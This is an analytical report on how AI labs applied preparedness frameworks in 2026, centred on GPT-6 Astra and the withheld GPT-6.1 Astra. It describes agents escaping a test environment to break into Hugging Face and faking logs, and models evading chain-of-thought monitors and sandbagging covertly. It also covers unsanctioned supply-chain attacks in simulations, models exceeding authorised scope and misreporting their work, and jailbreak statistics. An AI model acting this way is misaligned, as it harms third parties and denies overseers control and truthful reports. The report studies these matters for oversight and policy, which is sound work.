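Without the break-in, the framework would still have required safeguards for Astra during development and before release. But they might well have been weaker, because OpenAI learned from the break-in how to protect the model. Isolated environments, tighter network access and monitoring of tests all address weaknesses that the agents had exploited in July. Constantin reports that OpenAI had not been monitoring the research model until then.

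### Did OpenAI follow the halt clause?

Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Whether OpenAI complied depends on when that clause took effect.

One possibility is 1 September, when OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical. In that case there was nothing left to halt, because the same announcement set out what the safeguards had to achieve and concluded that Astra's were already good enough for release.

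The other possibility is 7 August, when OpenAI first treated Astra as possibly Critical. Press accounts took this view: Axios reported that the framework required OpenAI to slow Astra's development until the right safeguards were in place, and Forlini wrote that it committed the company to pausing development at the threshold. If they are right, OpenAI followed the clause only in part, because it let compliant work on Astra continue. Its announcement that day listed steps "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely", and Version 2 requires a halt to "further development" in those same words.

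OpenAI could reply that its 7 August list of controls was the specification, and that development could continue wherever it had applied those controls. This is a fair reading of a vague clause. But the list outlined measures that OpenAI was still putting in place, and it covered security and monitoring in more detail than misuse.

OpenAI does not appear to have published a separate Critical standard, either then or later. It also released Astra without first updating the framework, as it had expected to do. The nearest thing to a standard is a short passage in the announcement of 1 September, with two requirements:

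- The safeguards must robustly prevent malicious users from using Astra to attack unknown flaws in hardened critical systems, or to carry out whole attacks on hardened targets.
- The model must meet a very high standard of alignment, and the safeguards must also quickly detect and contain any unauthorised action that could cause significant harm.

Both requirements are sensible goals, but OpenAI didn't state how often the model must refuse, how long an expert must need to defeat the safeguards, or how many harmful actions a monitor may miss. The system card's chapter on safeguards summarises an internal Safeguards Report, which the Safety Advisory Group and leadership used to approve the release. If OpenAI set exact thresholds, they are probably in that report, which it keeps private partly because the details could help attackers.

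Acting on doubt gave OpenAI an extra 25 days to prepare, but it also meant that OpenAI never had to meet the clause's strictest requirement, a complete halt, while its safeguards were unfinished. Another company could avoid that requirement on purpose by leaving a model at "cannot rule out" until its safeguards were ready and only then calling it Critical. Nothing suggests that OpenAI did this. It ran further tests in those weeks, and the results were strong.

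### The evidence for the designation

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench was the most striking result but one of the least reliable, because some of it evidently reflected material in its training data. The test gives a model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and measures how far it can get towards a working attack. Astra scored 100% even at the lowest setting for reasoning effort. But in one task it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and attacked with a different one it recalled.

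Astra took control of the program far more often than Sol did on OpenAI's replacement set of 20 flaws, and used far less computing per attempt. Those flaws became public only after Astra's training data ended. Astra also found two previously unknown flaws and used them in its attacks, which it can't have done from memory.

The expert tests came closest to the wording of the Critical threshold. In these tests, Astra broke into a hardened browser and operating system without technical ideas from people. It could search the web and divide the work among up to 64 copies of itself.

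Another new test measured whether Astra and Sol could break software similar to what OpenAI uses to contain its own models. Astra broke 10 of 22 targets and Sol broke one, and all but one of the flaws they exploited were previously unknown. OpenAI doesn't rely on this software alone for containment, but the result is directly relevant to the July incident, in which the agents escaped through a flaw in a shared service.

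Irregular, the outside security company, also found a large improvement. Astra solved 63% of its easy challenges on real systems, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, while Sol had solved between 14% and 17% at each level. Irregular concluded that people could use Astra to put real systems at meaningful risk, although Astra had not succeeded against fully hardened targets. In one browser test, for example, Astra took over the program that runs JavaScript, but Irregular had switched off the barrier that normally separates this program from the rest of the computer.

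The finding therefore rests mainly on two attacks that OpenAI staged and judged itself. OpenAI didn't state which of the two Critical conditions Astra had met, although its summary follows the first, about unknown flaws in many hardened systems. It also softened "without human intervention" to "without a person guiding each step". A stricter reader could have kept Astra at High. The designation counts in OpenAI's favour, because the company had a plausible argument for avoiding the duties attached to Critical and didn't use it.

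### Protection against misuse

On a set of jailbreaks meant to obtain forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. This gap somewhat exaggerates the improvement. OpenAI had other AI models write the prompts and instructed them to defeat earlier GPT models, which partly explains Sol's low score. To check that Astra hadn't just learned to refuse the attacks it saw in training, OpenAI took half of the prompts from an attacker not used to train Astra.

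OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards that protect the released product. On its own, a refusal rate of 91.5% would not stop an attacker who kept trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who tried five times would succeed at least once about 36% of the time (1 − 0.915⁵).

Restricting access appears to do much more. At launch, OpenAI gave Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions only to a small group of testers, and it planned to extend them to vetted defenders through the Daybreak Blue programme. In OpenAI's tests, the standard version of Astra completed 2.4% of requests to build a demonstration attack on a known flaw, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. For simulated attacks that test an organisation's defences, the figures were 7.4% and 76.9%.

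Most of the protection therefore depends on who gets into the programme. OpenAI considers the theft of a trusted user's account a threat, and individual members must turn on extra account security before they can use Daybreak Blue. Even with Daybreak Blue access, Astra fully completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced hacking requests.

OpenAI also tested the complete system against attacks before release. Four private testing companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which had to both unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to hack well. OpenAI's own automated searches did find new jailbreaks that produced help with attacks, and it added protections against them. This is a better result than in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with six known universal jailbreaks still to fix, although OpenAI itself wrote the criteria for a serious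 jailbreak.

Legitimate users bear some of the cost, because the safeguards can interrupt even long tasks or work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

### Monitoring a model that can hide its reasoning

A second set of safeguards is meant to catch Astra if it attacks something without being asked. Inside OpenAI, detectors check the model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI estimates that this uses computing equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored work uses. If OpenAI monitored half of its model use, the monitoring would use about 10% of the computing for all of it.

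OpenAI extended similar monitoring to outside users of Astra, but it has gaps. The monitor works alongside the model and doesn't approve each action in advance, so Astra could do harm before the monitor steps in. For some API requests, the system can send an alert but can't pause the work.

Much of this monitoring relies on reading the model's chain of thought. In its summary on release day, OpenAI admitted that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol. According to the system card, this is because Astra writes shorter reasoning, leaves out the incriminating parts more often, and has more control over what it writes. When OpenAI told the models to follow an odd rule in their reasoning, such as alternating capital and small letters, Astra managed it in 60.9% of medium-length cases and Sol in 16.1%. In one example, Astra filled its reasoning with a description of a sunlit desk and still answered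 a history question correctly.

Astra can also do more than Sol without writing any reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that, with no written steps, Astra has a 50% chance of solving a maths problem that takes a human 30.9 minutes. For Sol, the estimate was 3.6 minutes. AISI warned that Astra might have seen some of the problems before. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how well monitors work overall.

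OpenAI tested whether monitors could catch Astra when it was told to attack a planted target. A monitor with access to both the model's actions and its reasoning caught every successful attack. A monitor with access only to the reasoning did worse once Astra knew about the monitor, even though nobody had asked Astra to hide anything. In some of those attacks, Astra wrote no reasoning.

Sandbagging is harder to detect, because a deliberately wrong answer looks like an honest mistake. When OpenAI told the models to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to avoid detection, a monitor reading their reasoning caught nearly all of Sol's wrong answers but under 11% of Astra's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch covert sandbagging by Astra, which weakens the tests behind its High and Critical ratings.

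OpenAI justified releasing Astra anyway by saying that the model's alignment is the main protection and monitoring is an extra layer. It also promised not to accept further losses "beyond a limit" without new ways to demonstrate alignment. It did not state the limit, so outsiders won't be able to tell when a later model has passed it.

### How well aligned is Astra?

Astra behaved better than Sol in two of OpenAI's tests. For the first, OpenAI took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face break-in, and planted vulnerable services nearby that a model could attack to cheat. Sol mounted a substantial attack on them in 55.4% of attempts, and Astra never did. For the second, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its staff had given to AI models. Its monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. Astra's cases included using a secret credential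 without permission and weakening a safeguard to finish a job.

AISI tested a similar temptation and got a more worrying result. It gave Astra difficult hacking challenges in a simulation where someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. According to AISI's findings in OpenAI's system card, Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 attempts, or 12%. It wrote malicious code for projects unrelated to the task, invented false identities, and made useful contributions first to build trust. These are supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on. When the instructions more clearly ruled out using the internet, the number fell to 2 in 500.

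AISI reported on its own site on 28 September that Astra did this more often in simulations than previous OpenAI models. This appears to conflict with OpenAI's description of Astra as its most aligned model to date. Both can be true, because OpenAI's test offered two planted services while AISI's offered what looked like the whole internet, and a model can learn to leave one kind of target alone and still attack another. OpenAI added a similar point to the system card six days after release, saying that a zero result in one test doesn't show that Astra will respect every limit elsewhere.

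The strongest reason to discount AISI's result is that Astra often suspected it was in a simulation, and sometimes correctly pointed out flaws in it. It may have attacked only because it believed that nothing was real. AISI couldn't tell, and was running more experiments to find out. But AISI noted that in earlier real incidents, models from other companies had wrongly decided that parts of their surroundings were simulated before going out of bounds. AISI had also seen such behaviour in one of its own tests, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack and the agents' actions affected real people and organisations.

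The same doubt applies to Astra's good results. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version. It found that Astra falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs of one test, compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. But in 41% to 51% of samples at high effort settings, Astra mentioned in its reasoning that it was being tested. Apollo therefore did not regard the low rates of misbehaviour as substantial evidence in either direction.

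OpenAI thus relied most on the protection with the least certain evidence. The tests better support its access limits and monitors that can see a model's actions. The drop from 60 attacks to two also suggests a simple precaution, writing explicit limits into every instruction, though users will often forget to do so.

### Harm since the release

On the day of release, OECD's *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026), an entry in an international AI incident monitor, recorded no actual harm from Astra. In the three months since, it appears that no serious harm has been publicly traced to the released model.

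The absence of known harm is mildly reassuring. Astra went out to many users, and if its safeguards had failed badly, someone would probably have noticed a wave of attacks. But a few failures could easily have stayed hidden. Victims of a cyberattack may never learn which tools the attacker used, and the public didn't hear about the June break-in at Australia's Medicare portal until September. The absence of known harm also doesn't show whether the delay was necessary, because nobody knows what would have happened if OpenAI had released Astra in early August with the safeguards it had then.

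## Models withheld or cancelled before release

On 28 September 2026, 25 days after the delayed release of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the new model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). This is the clearest public example of a company cancelling a release over test results. It is much less clear that a capability threshold was the reason, and the same is true of other models that companies have held back.

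### What GPT-6.1 Astra did wrong

OpenAI had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding tool. It expected the model to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one on staying within the scope a user had authorised and the other on reporting what it had done (Kanchwala, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026). Jain also told reporters that the model would go beyond the original request without checking back.

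These two failings are worse together. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix one fault in a program, and the agent also switches off a security check that is in its way. The person can switch the check back on if the agent reports this, but otherwise nobody knows there is anything to repair. People also have fewer chances to notice the problem when a model needs less supervision.

OpenAI gave few details. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford said the company had not publicly explained what it meant by scope and authorisation. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, added that the published information doesn't show how likely this model was to cause harm. The best guide to the tests is the system card for GPT-6 Astra, which describes one group of tests on obeying restrictions and another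 on deceiving users, including a test with a broken search tool. GPT-6.1 Astra probably failed similar tests.

Without scores, outsiders can't tell how strict the standard was. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope, so the cancelled model may have done worse than GPT-6 Astra but still better than Sol. However, on the day of the cancellation, AISI published its finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outside software projects in simulations. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) quotes Robert Kirk, who leads AISI's alignment testing, as writing that "it still attacks, including targets it stated were real". OpenAI had therefore released one model with a known tendency to exceed its limits and cancelled the next because its tendency was stronger.

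### A failure of behaviour

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do if asked or if it tries, while the two evaluations that GPT-6.1 Astra failed concern what a model does during ordinary work. Further training can make a model more deceptive without making it better at hacking, or the reverse.

Press accounts of the cancellation mention alignment tests but not a new capability level, so as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, the cancelled model had not crossed a new threshold. In November, within two months of the cancellation, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, its first release at the High threshold for AI self-improvement.

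Version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists only security controls for a model at this threshold. OpenAI did somewhat more. Mowshowitz credits the company for admitting that the model had reached the threshold and for stepping up its monitoring and alignment checks, but doubts that these steps would be enough "if it mattered most".

### Does the framework deserve the credit?

There is a good argument that OpenAI's preparedness framework barred the release of the model between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Both of those models were at Critical in cybersecurity, so the one between them was almost certainly at least High. OpenAI can release a model at either level only if its safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk of severe harm, including harm from a misaligned model. On 1 September, OpenAI had interpreted this as requiring a very high standard of alignment from a Critical model, and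 it relied on alignment as the main protection when it released GPT-6 Astra. A successor that exceeded its authority and misreported its actions would have lacked that protection. On this reading, the model's high capability level triggered the safeguard requirement, and the behaviour tests showed that OpenAI couldn't meet it.

However, another OpenAI rule would have given the same result. After the sycophantic GPT-4o update in 2025, the company decided that deception and unreliability could block a launch. That rule is not part of the Preparedness Framework and doesn't depend on how capable the model is. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to hold the model back, since few businesses want an agent that does unrequested work and describes it inaccurately.

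One way to separate these explanations is to ask whether OpenAI would have released a much weaker model with the same two results. If so, the framework made the difference; if not, it was at most one of several sufficient reasons. Jain's published remarks mention a bar and company standards, which fits either answer. The framework therefore deserves partial credit. Its text, as OpenAI had interpreted it four weeks earlier, called for this decision, but nobody has shown that the decision depended on it.

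OpenAI stopped GPT-6.1 Astra before any publicly known incident involving the model. But earlier incidents had shaped the tests. OpenAI introduced a new set of alignment evaluations with GPT-6 Astra, and built one of them from the hardest tasks in ExploitGym, the test during which its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI caught this kind of behaviour more quickly in September because it had missed it in May, June and July.

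### What OpenAI gave up

Most news outlets wrote that OpenAI had scrapped the model's launch, but Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* called it a delay. Both descriptions are partly right, because OpenAI dropped this version but told reporters that it would build later versions of GPT-6 on the same base model (the product of pretraining, before the further training that shapes behaviour). It was therefore discarding only the further training, which is the last and cheapest part of the work. An early September commentary on the forum LessWrong mentioned that GPT-6.1 already existed and estimated that most of its training needed about a week.

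OpenAI had meant to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October. It published the system card for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so customers got a new model between 17 and 47 days later than planned, depending on the intended October date.

Scrapping the launch probably cost OpenAI more in lost business than in retraining. The news came out the day before DevDay, OpenAI's event for developers, and Jackson reports that some users promised to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson considered the decision right but thinks no private company should make such decisions alone. In response to the suspicion that OpenAI scrapped the launch for publicity, to make its models seem powerful, Jackson says investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems. That makes a publicity stunt less likely but doesn't rule it out.

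### What had changed by November

The evidence that OpenAI had fixed both problems is mixed. According to the system card summary that Mowshowitz reviews, GPT-6.2 Astra and the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, particularly those of agents doing long tasks. If those evaluations include the ones on authorised scope, OpenAI had reduced that problem to the level of its last release.

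Both GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work. This resembles one of the two failings for which OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The system card has a section called "Blocker Deception", so OpenAI examined the problem and released the models anyway. The regression may have been smaller than GPT-6.1 Astra's, or OpenAI may have thought its safeguards could handle it. But the summary compares the new models with GPT-6 Astra, not with the cancelled model, so readers can't see how much OpenAI had improved in those weeks.

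OpenAI found that the models also resisted jailbreaks less well than GPT-6 Astra, and adjusted which requests they refuse. Mowshowitz thinks this solved only part of the problem. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising tests, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Mowshowitz argues that if models increasingly recognise tests, similar scores from one model to the next mean that alignment is getting worse. That conclusion is a little too strong, because better training could also raise scores by improving behaviour, but similar scores are weaker evidence of good behaviour than they used to be.

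On 18 November, the day after the system card, OpenAI wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* that its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. The release dates do not settle whether this is true. OpenAI put GPT-5.6 on general release 77 days after GPT-5.5, before the break-in at Hugging Face came to light. GPT-6 Astra followed 56 days later, and GPT-6.2 Astra about 75 days after that. The gaps did not get longer, but OpenAI may have been planning much shorter ones, since GPT-6.1 Astra would have come four to eight weeks after GPT-6 Astra.

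### How much can a behaviour test show?

Tests of behaviour usefully supplement capability thresholds, because the break-in at Hugging Face had more to do with what the agents were inclined to do than with a capability rating. But models can recognise tests, so a pass may be weak evidence, and a failure is somewhat more informative.

Barez also pointed out that training a model to do better on the tests it failed doesn't necessarily remove the cause. OpenAI would need evidence that the improvement holds in situations the tests don't cover. The risk that a flawed model passes grows if a company keeps making new versions from the same base model until one passes. If each of three versions has a serious hidden problem and an independent 20% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Fresh tests that played no part in the retraining would reduce this risk.

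Baronchelli objects that groups of AI agents can behave in ways that tests of a single agent don't predict, and that the size of the group can change the outcome. OpenAI's agents shared a message board in July, so a version that stays within its limits when working alone might still exceed them among hundreds of copies.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In spring 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations because it was concerned about how well the model could find and exploit software flaws. The restriction was meant to let defenders repair some of those flaws before attackers had similar tools.

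Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this restriction. It required a delay only for models that could automate AI research, a threshold that Anthropic did not declare met until November. The restriction was therefore voluntary, and Anthropic imposed it because of the danger rather than because a capability threshold had been met.

This reflects well on Anthropic's judgement but is little evidence about its framework. By contrast, version 2 of OpenAI's framework would have required safeguards before the release of a model with strong hacking abilities, and it accepts limiting access to trustworthy people as one such safeguard. Anthropic restricted its model more visibly than any other company that spring, although its written policy required this the least. That is a reason to be cautious about predicting a company's conduct from its policy, in either direction, since a company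 that restrains itself by choice can also choose to stop.

Several months after the first restricted release, Anthropic had widened access only partly and still kept its Mythos models from the general public. On 1 September it launched Claude Fable 5.1 along with Claude Mythos 5.1, but reserved Mythos 5.1 for hand-picked organisations, according to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026). Two days later OpenAI also restricted access to GPT-6 Astra. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited the model to businesses so that they could address vulnerabilities, and compares this with the release of Mythos.

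It is hard to say whether a restricted release counts as a stop, because that depends on what the company would otherwise have done. The restriction held the model back if the company would have sold it to everyone, but gave some customers earlier access if the company would have kept it internal. OpenAI made the second argument about GPT-Rosalind, its model for biology research. According to *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal*, a spokesperson said that trusted access lets the company "make more capable systems available sooner to verified users", though it was unclear why OpenAI had restricted this model in particular.

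Restricting which customers can use a model also does not prevent accidents during testing. Claude Mythos 5, a later model in the same series, published harmful software while it was being tested.

### The open-weight model of 2025

OpenAI had also delayed a release over safety in the summer of 2025. The model was open-weight, meaning that anyone would be able to download, run and retrain it. On 11 July, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI would not release it the following week as planned, because the company needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas. He pointed out that OpenAI could not take the model back once it was public. He had already postponed it a month earlier because of an unexpected research result. OpenAI released the model on 5 August in two sizes, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, so the second delay lasted about three weeks.

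Because anyone can retrain such a model, OpenAI's researchers simulated an attack by training the larger version to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve capture-the-flag challenges with coding tools. The retrained model stayed below High in both areas and generally did worse than o3, an OpenAI model that was also below High and whose files are not public. It was slightly better at biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI concluded that releasing it would not substantially add to what attackers could already get.

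Version 2 of the framework calls for this kind of test when OpenAI plans to publish a model's files, so the framework probably influenced what OpenAI did before the release. OpenAI delayed the model to find out whether it had reached the High threshold, and released it after deciding that it hadn't. A rule based on thresholds ought to work this way when a mistake would be permanent. Nobody outside OpenAI knows, however, how much of the testing took place during those three weeks.

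### The training halt of September 2026

On 27 September 2026, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had halted training of its latest models. The next day, OpenAI confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra. The reported halt was separate from the August pauses, since OpenAI had restarted its largest planned run on 28 August. The timing matches the halt that followed the DNS incident of 20 September and lasted until 1 October.

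The halt may have made it harder to get GPT-6.1 Astra ready for release. If it covered that model, OpenAI couldn't have retrained or retested it in late September, and an October launch would have left little time to do so afterwards. None of the reports connects the two decisions, and Jain's explanation doesn't depend on the halt.

*Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI moved training and evaluation of frontier models into offline environments and set its strongest models to attack the barriers. The models found ways to escape hardened virtual machines (software that imitates a separate computer), new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between tasks that OpenAI meant to keep apart. The agents had exploited the same kinds of weakness in the summer, but this time OpenAI was looking for them. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI added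 in November that work now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, and that it can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. On 20 September, stopping the work had taken more than two and a half hours.

### Stops that nobody outside can see

All these cases became public because a company announced them or a newspaper found out. The table shows how.

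| Case | What the company held back | Was a capability threshold the reason? | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Release, for about three weeks | No, but OpenAI tested whether the model had reached one | Altman announced it |
| Claude Mythos Preview, spring 2026 | General access | No, although dangerous ability was | Anthropic announced it |
| Training halt, September 2026 | Training and evaluation, for about 11 days | No, an incident was | The Guardian reported it a week after the incident |
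| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release, permanently | Not directly; it failed behaviour tests | The Wall Street Journal reported it and OpenAI confirmed it the same day |

A company can also drop a model without telling anyone, or move an unpublished launch date. If OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-6.1 Astra, most people would have seen only GPT-6 Astra in September, GPT-6.2 Astra in November and a gap in the numbering. The public record of stopped releases is therefore a biased sample, and nobody knows how many are missing.

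The bias affects the recorded reasons for stopping releases as well as the number of stops. A company gains some credit by announcing that it held back a model because it was too powerful, but loses some by admitting that its safeguards were late. If companies disclosed 80% of the stops that make them look responsible and 20% of those that embarrass them, five stops of each kind would appear in the public record as four of the first and one of the second. A company can also describe a disappointing model as dangerous, and outsiders can't check this without test scores.

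Incidents are more likely to become public than cancelled releases. An incident often has a victim who can report it, as Hugging Face did before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. The public learns of a cancelled release only if the company discloses it or someone leaks it. Even if frameworks often stopped releases, the public would hear mostly about their failures. A short list of known stops therefore doesn't prove that frameworks rarely work, but this reporting bias isn't evidence that they do work.

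In Version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promises to publish test results for major releases. That promise doesn't cover the scores that led it to cancel GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was never released. Barez asked for "a way to determine how these decisions were made". OpenAI could largely provide this by publishing a short system card for each cancelled model, with the planned launch date, the failed tests and the rule it applied. The card would give attackers very little useful information.

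## Who can enforce a stop from outside the company

A preparedness framework is voluntary unless a law penalizes the company for breaking it. California and the European Union now have such laws. In June 2026, the US government temporarily kept two companies' newest models from the public, although it had no law written for that purpose.

### California's duty to comply

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and "comply with" it. The compliance requirement makes a company's own promises enforceable.

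Companies must also summarise their risk assessments by the time they release a new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from internal use. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, and 24 hours if it puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

SB 53 does not give any authority the power to block a release. Only California's Attorney General can enforce the law's duties, by suing for a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company under the strictest rules. Companies can weaken their frameworks as long as they publish the new text and their reasons within 30 days of a material change.

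The reporting duty is narrow too. Most types of critical safety incident involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. SB 53 defines catastrophic harm as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. Lawmakers limited some types to cases that actually cause harm and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

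The break-in at Hugging Face injured nobody, so it probably counts only under the one remaining type, in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Mission Local reports that OpenAI's agents faked parts of their activity logs. But this type excludes tests designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI could argue that a hacking test is one. State lawmakers told Mission Local it was "unclear" whether AI companies were following state law.

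### Which OpenAI document the law covers

OpenAI designated its Frontier Governance Framework of 28 May 2026 as its framework under SB 53. It still uses the Preparedness Framework for practices that go beyond what the law requires.

The two documents describe nearly the same thresholds for biology and cybersecurity, but the Frontier Governance Framework has no equivalent to the other document's halt in development at the Critical threshold. In the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. OpenAI may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable.

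An Attorney General who wanted to penalise a breach of the halt clause might therefore have to show that the Preparedness Framework is also part of OpenAI's legal framework. OpenAI wrote that the two documents "together describe" its practices, which gives some support for this. OpenAI may have limited the legal document to what the law requires, but its strongest promise is now outside the document that a court would look at first.

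The newer document is broader in one respect, because it covers loss of control, including a model evading its developer's controls. That is closer to what happened in July than any threshold in the Preparedness Framework. But the document applies to models that OpenAI has released, and only in some cases to internal use, so the research model mainly responsible for the break-in may not have been covered.

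### What the European Union can do

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks and to report serious incidents without undue delay. They can use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Companies that sign it agree to write a safety framework, follow it, and report on each model to the European Commission's AI Office.

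OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for following the Code. If OpenAI finds that it hasn't done so, it has promised to write and carry out a plan to fix the problem. It will also update its report on a model if it has reason to believe that the report's justification for accepting the risk no longer holds.

Unlike California, the EU can stop a model. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (2026) reports that since 2 August the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could in principle act before a model causes harm, but developers don't need its approval to release one, so it has to find the problem and intervene itself.

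### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026, The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). The dispute was over the protections against a misaligned model that version 2 of the Preparedness Framework lists for High capability in cybersecurity.

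OpenAI replied that it needed these protections only if a model also had long-range autonomy. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified this in the system card. GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in indirect tests, and the Safety Advisory Group agreed. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy organisation, responded that the wording "doesn't look ambiguous" to him.

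The critics' reading fits the text better, because the framework doesn't make autonomy a condition for these safeguards. OpenAI also handled its doubts inconsistently. It rated the model High because it couldn't rule that level out, but when it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy, it treated the lack of evidence as a reason not to add protections.

The Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no penalty or finding appears to have followed. Fortune (2026) returned to the dispute in July, when the Hugging Face break-in led experts to question OpenAI's compliance with the same safeguard. The complaint came five months before the break-in, and a ruling in that time could have settled when OpenAI needed protections against misaligned models, though not necessarily whether they applied to tests.

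### Washington's two interventions in June

The US government acted faster and with less legal process. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company concluded it had to switch both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known US use of export controls of this kind.

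According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), officials had described a jailbreak of Fable 5 and given only verbal evidence of it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration in which the technique revealed a few minor, known software flaws, and found that other public models could identify them without a jailbreak. A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to problems with the release, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

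The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 after 18 days (Axios, *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5*, 2026). Anthropic announced that it would give federal authorities future models to test before release (Bove, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, 2026). It also planned to work with Amazon, Microsoft and Google to develop a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks.

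While those controls were still in force, the government asked OpenAI to limit access to GPT-5.6. OpenAI began a preview with around 20 companies on 26 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the government the customers' names and received feedback on them. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the model, and OpenAI released it generally on 9 July.

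A source told Axios that the government had given OpenAI a green light. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted" and pointed to an executive order of 2 June that rules out mandatory licensing. The official was formally right, but OpenAI received the request while the government was keeping a rival's best model off the market, so refusing would have been risky.

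OpenAI had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol was below the Critical threshold, so its framework didn't require the limited preview. The preview's limits also applied only to customers, so they could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face, which began inside OpenAI.

### Investigations after the break-ins

Official investigations began after the summer's incidents became public. In August, California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, announced a formal investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and at the end of September he served a subpoena on OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Bonta already had some leverage over the company. In 2025, he approved OpenAI's restructuring in exchange for a binding agreement that included an internal committee to review each model's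 safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico report.

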